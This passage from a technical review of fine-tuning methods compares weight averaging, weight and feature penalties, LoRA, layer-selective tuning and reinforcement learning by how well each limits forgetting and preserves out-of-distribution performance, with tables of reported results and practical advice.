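| Linear probing | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Average of CLIP and linear probing, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |

Averaging the weights of the pre-trained and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the pre-trained one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually gives a useless network.

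This result is weaker evidence that drift caused the damage than it appears. Returning to the original model would recover 4.8 points of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but averaging the two models gained 8.3 points and beat both, so part of the gain comes from combining what they learned. Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models often make different mistakes. With linear probing, the original model was also more confident on shifted images and the tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the combined prediction tended to follow the model that was more accurate on each kind of image.

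With full fine-tuning, the method raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points on ImageNet and six other datasets. With linear probing, it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. The developer still has to choose α, and ID accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet scores within 0.3 points, but out-of-distribution scores up to 8 points apart. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

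Later results are more mixed on ImageNet-RIB, the benchmark that involves fine-tuning a model on one unusual version of ImageNet and testing it on seven others. The table shows the change in OOD accuracy that Hwang and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16 models with different pre-training. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes in weights, with a larger penalty for weights that matter more to the old model's output. LoRA is the low-rank method discussed below.

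| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI's captioned images | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |

WiSE-FT turned a loss into a gain for the ImageNet-21K model but left the two models with the most pre-training data about 20 points below where they started. In a related test with heads built from category names, OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP model lost 29.1 points with WiSE-FT, compared with 24.1 under ordinary fine-tuning. When fine-tuning does this much damage, the midpoint between the pre-trained and fine-tuned models can also perform badly.

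### Penalties on weights and on features

A penalty limits drift while training is still going on. L2-SP penalises the squared distance from the pre-trained weights, much like the pull that preserved deleted rules in the artificial grammar:

loss = task loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The constant λ sets the strength. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, argued that distance between weights is the wrong thing to penalise, because very different weights can produce the same outputs. Their method, LDIFS, penalises movement of the features:

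loss = task loss + λ · average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²

Here Φ(x) is a single vector that joins a training image's features from several layers, and Φ₀(x) is the corresponding vector from the pre-trained model. Preserving only the last layer's features did little to prevent forgetting.

They fine-tuned a CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on ten tasks in turn, starting from a classification head built from the category names. Before and after fine-tuning, they trained linear probes on the model's features for other tasks. Each table cell gives accuracy on the fine-tuned task, then the average change in probe accuracy on seven or eight other tasks.

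| Fine-tuning task | Ordinary | L2-SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.3 / −11.1 | 96.5 / −2.8 | 97.0 / −0.7 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.7 / −8.8 | 99.4 / −2.9 | 99.6 / +1.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.5 / −5.9 | 97.4 / −3.1 | 98.5 / +1.1 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.8 / −5.7 | 98.5 / −2.6 | 98.5 / +0.9 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 95.8 / −3.8 | 94.1 / −0.9 | 95.2 / +0.4 |
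| Textures (DTD) | 77.2 / −3.0 | 73.0 / −3.7 | 78.1 / +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7 / −1.6 | 97.7 / +1.0 | 97.4 / +1.0 |
| Cars | 83.5 / −1.6 | 82.6 / −1.1 | 85.5 / −0.4 |
| ImageNet | 82.0 / −1.3 | 80.9 / −0.2 | 82.1 / +0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6 / −1.0 | 87.8 / +0.7 | 87.9 / +0.8 |

Fine-tuning on digit recognition hurt performance on other tasks the most, while fine-tuning on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, which cover many kinds of object, hurt it little. Averaged over the ten tasks, ordinary fine-tuning lowered performance on other tasks by 4.4 points and L2-SP lowered it by 1.6, while LDIFS raised it by 0.5. On the fine-tuned task itself, L2-SP scored about 1.1 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, and LDIFS scored no lower. Starting from a head trained by linear probing, as in LP-FT, improved the average change on other tasks to −2.6 points for ordinary fine-tuning, +0.3 for L2-SP and +0.9 for LDIFS.

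This is good evidence that feature drift caused the losses. LDIFS let the weights move further than L2-SP did, yet the model forgot less. The penalty used only images from the fine-tuning task, but feature drift also decreased on other datasets. However, probe accuracy depends directly on the features, which gives an advantage to methods that limit feature drift, and high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model's own output is preserved.

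The same OpenAI model was fine-tuned on the same car photographs in two studies. Hwang and colleagues found that its ImageNet accuracy with a head built from category names fell from about 60% to 6%. Mukhoti and colleagues found that new probes on other tasks lost only 1.6 points. The training settings and test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the larger drop came from a mismatch between the changed features and the old head.

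LDIFS protected some backbones better than others. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a masked autoencoder lost 5.1 points on other tasks without the LDIFS penalty and 1.6 with it. A CLIP model with the same architecture lost 2.9 points without the penalty and none with it.

### Low-rank updates

LoRA freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

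If W₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA's low rank limits how many directions an update can use, but not how far it can go in them, so LoRA doesn't necessarily stay close to the pre-trained model. In the ImageNet-RIB table above, LoRA lost 3.6 points for the LAION-2B model. When Hwang and colleagues skipped the earlier ImageNet training and used a head built from category names, LoRA lost 52.5 of the model's original 53.5 points, while full fine-tuning lost 37.4. With the smaller ViT-B/32 architecture, LoRA lost 19.4 points and full fine-tuning lost 33.0. LoRA saves memory, but its effect on robustness needs testing in each case. It also tends to reach lower accuracy on the new task than full fine-tuning.

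### Choosing layers by the kind of shift

Partial fine-tuning usually freezes the early layers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained on a large dataset and adapted it to a shifted dataset with few labels. They tuned one block at a time, anywhere in the network, and found that the best block to tune depends on what has changed in the data.

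- If the images themselves look different, for example because of blur or noise, tuning the first block works best.
- If the categories contain new kinds of member, such as different vegetables, a middle block works best.
- If the relation between features and labels has changed, the last layer works best.

The reasoning is that each kind of shift makes only part of the network wrong. Noise changes what edges look like but not how edges combine into a cat, so the later layers can stay as they are. Training all layers on a few hundred examples will also change some that were already right.

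Two natural shifts fit the pattern. Camelyon17 contains medical images whose lighting varies between hospitals. In the FMoW satellite images, the shape and spacing of buildings vary between regions. The table gives a CLIP model's accuracy on the new distribution.

| Layers tuned | Camelyon17 (%) | FMoW (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding (the first layer) | 95.6 | 36.0 |
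| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Tuning the wrong block can give worse results than full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tried selecting layers automatically by the size of their gradients, which beat full fine-tuning but not the best manual choice. The advantage of tuning one block shrank with more labelled examples and with the AdamW optimiser.

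Training only some layers helped most when there were no labels. In one test, the model adapted to a stream of corrupted ImageNet images by making its predictions on each image more confident and consistent. Accuracy was 46.5% without adaptation, 1.8% when all layers could change, and 49.0% when only the first block could. The later layers must therefore still have been usable, and training them ruined the model.

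### Protecting the strongest directions

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) lies between ordinary fine-tuning and L2-SP. It protects the part of each weight matrix that connects its k strongest input directions with its k strongest output directions:

loss = task loss + λ · sum over matrices of ‖U_kᵀ(W − W₀)V_k‖²

U_k and V_k hold those output and input directions, which come from the singular value decomposition of W₀. The penalty disappears when k = 0 and becomes L2-SP when k is as large as possible. The default is k = 768.

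The paper uses these directions in place of the ones to which the model's output is most sensitive, which take too much computation to find in a large model. The two sets match only partly. In the first attention layer, the strongest 5% of the matrix by this measure captured about 20% of the gradient energy, so most of the sensitivity lay outside it.

The penalty also restricts some rotations much more than others. Turning a strong direction by 10 degrees towards another protected direction creates a new entry in the protected block equal to 17% of the original strength. Turning it as far towards an unprotected direction changes the block by only 1.5%, because 1 − cos 10° is 0.015. The penalty therefore mostly stops strong directions from mixing with one another and does less to stop them from turning towards weak ones.

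The models learned from worked mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks (ID) and six on other subjects (OOD).

| Model | ID / OOD before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rotation-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 / 41.6 | 25.7 / 43.3 | 26.0 / 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.5 / 54.1 | 37.8 / 52.7 | 39.2 / 53.4 |

The Llama model had no drop in OOD performance for the penalty to repair. In the Qwen model, the penalty recovered about half of a 1.4-point drop and also raised the mathematics score. These effects are small. The penalty took only 6% more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning, but it raised peak memory use by more than 60%.

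### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In on-policy reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using both this method and supervised fine-tuning, with dozens of settings for each. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their performance on unrelated benchmarks.

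Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the base model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on inputs from the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = average of ln( π₀(y) / π(y) ) over answers y from the base model

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the base model and the trained model give to answer y.

Correct solutions to the same task can differ in how close they are to the base model. Suppose a network is shown a digit and must give any even label if the digit is even and any odd label if it is odd. For some image of a 4, it starts with a probability of 40% for "4", 10% for "0" and 50% for odd labels. Keeping only the correct answers in their original proportions gives 80% for "4" and 20% for "0". The KL divergence of this solution from the base model (with the trained model now first in the formula) is ln(1/0.5), or 0.69. Training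 the network to label every even digit "0" leads to a solution with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Both solutions are always correct, but the second requires a much bigger change in behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct solution closest to the base model.

They then used R², the share of variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for, to compare how well different quantities predicted forgetting in this task.

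| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, base model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Feature drift was a poor predictor because the two training methods produced different amounts of forgetting for the same amount of drift. The LDIFS results are consistent with this, since they compared versions of supervised fine-tuning and measured forgetting with new probes, whereas KL divergence describes the model's output.

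A correlation this strong could still have a common cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues changed the KL divergence directly. For the digit task, they calculated the fully correct labels closest to the base model and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends more on the answers a model learns from than on the training algorithm. It remains unexplained why a large change on the new task should damage performance on old ones.

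Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) confirmed the difference in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also tested whether the difference came from the penalty on KL divergence that many reinforcement learning methods include. Removing the penalty had little effect, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

One of their results fits the theory less well. They used supervised fine-tuning on correct answers collected from the model before training. By the argument above, this should lead to the closest correct solution, but the models forgot much more than with reinforcement learning. This may be because training repeatedly on a fixed set of answers makes the model favour those answers. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, which is consistent with this explanation.

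If a model can already solve some of the problems, developers can train it on its own freshly generated answers, which takes less compute than full reinforcement learning. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the models were then less accurate on the new task, even with more training.

### The direction of a fixed amount of drift

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, posted in September 2026, turn the problem around. They set a limit δ on the KL divergence from the original model, measured on general inputs, and ask which update improves the task most within that limit. For a small update in direction u, the answer depends on the directional efficiency:

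η(u) = −gᵀu / √(uᵀFu)

The vector g is the gradient of the task loss, so the numerator is the improvement on the task. The matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the model's output is to each change in the weights, so the denominator is the drift. The best direction is −F⁻¹g.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the task improves by 2 per unit of change in the first and by 1 per unit in the second. The first weight also affects general behaviour far more: its entry in F is 100, while the second's is 1. Ordinary gradient descent moves in the direction (2, 1), with an efficiency of 5/√401, or 0.25. Moving only the second weight has an efficiency of 1, so freezing the first weight, despite its steeper gradient, gives four times the improvement for the same drift.

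This explains how freezing layers can help, but not which layers to freeze. Full fine-tuning can use every direction, including the best one, so restricting it helps only if training would otherwise take a worse direction. The formula also holds only for small updates.

Yuan and colleagues looked for better directions in practice by training Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on questions paired with only a final answer, then testing them on problems that need written reasoning. Full fine-tuning of the smaller model on 300,000 science questions initially worsened its reasoning and never raised it much above its starting level, while drift kept increasing. Tuning only some of the lowest and highest layers improved performance on the target task and preserved reasoning, and several similar choices of layers also worked. LoRA helped in only some settings.

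The claim in the paper's subtitle, that only direction matters, is true in the formula because the formula fixes the amount of drift. The experiments show that the choice of layers can decide whether fine-tuning succeeds, but good layers were found by trying several combinations, not by calculating their efficiency.

### Why the least drift is not the best

If less drift were always better, the best method would be not to train at all. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a study from May 2026, looked for the right amount in reward models, which score a language model's answers by how well people would like them. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from a smaller, less accurate model. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises movement of the last layer's features:

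loss = preference loss + λ · average of ‖h − h₀‖² / d

The average is over the answer tokens, h and h₀ are a token's features in the trained and original models, and d is the number of features. The table shows how many points each method gained over the smaller model that supplied the labels. Training used HelpSteer3, and the other two preference datasets are out-of-distribution (OOD).

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
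|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.75 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| LoRA with rank 8 instead of 16 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| L2-SP | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every limit on the change improved both OOD scores. Le and colleagues tried three strengths of their penalty, with λ at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The strongest penalty kept the features closest to the original model's, but the weakest gave the best scores on all three datasets. With the weakest penalty, the features moved less than they did without a penalty and more than they did with the stronger ones. Removing the penalty made the scores worse, so the best strength lies between 0 and 0.001, a range in which they tested only 0.0001.

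Limiting drift did not help in every case. With the penalty, a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its weaker teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Without it, the two scored about the same. None of the penalty strengths tested fixed this. The datasets also differ in prompts, answer style and labelling rules, so Le and colleagues do not claim that drift is the only cause of poor transfer. Even when models were trained on the datasets' own labels instead of the smaller model's, they scored on average 5.2 points lower than models trained and tested on the same dataset.

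### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the model has to keep, because that determines how to check whether it was kept.

| What must survive | Method to try first | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on shifted versions of the same task, in a model with a working head | Weight averaging, starting at α = 0.5 | A shifted test set that played no part in choosing α |
| Features that other tasks will use | A feature penalty on several layers | New linear probes on tasks outside the fine-tuning data |
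| A language model's general abilities | Fresh answers from the model itself, or self-distillation if it can't yet solve the task | Old benchmarks, with KL divergence on the new task as an early warning |
| Most of a network that has to adapt to a new data source with few labels | Tuning one block, chosen by the kind of shift | Separate labelled examples from the new source for choosing the block and for the final score |

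It makes sense to try any of these methods at several strengths and plot the old ability against accuracy on the new task. The plot should include ordinary fine-tuning with lower learning rates and earlier stopping points. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches the same combinations of old and new accuracy, the method has only slowed the training down.

Researchers comparing two pre-training methods should search for the best strength separately for each backbone, because the same λ can nearly freeze one backbone's features and barely affect another's. If no strength restores the lost property, the limit may apply to the wrong quantity. For example, a penalty on weights can still let the important features change.
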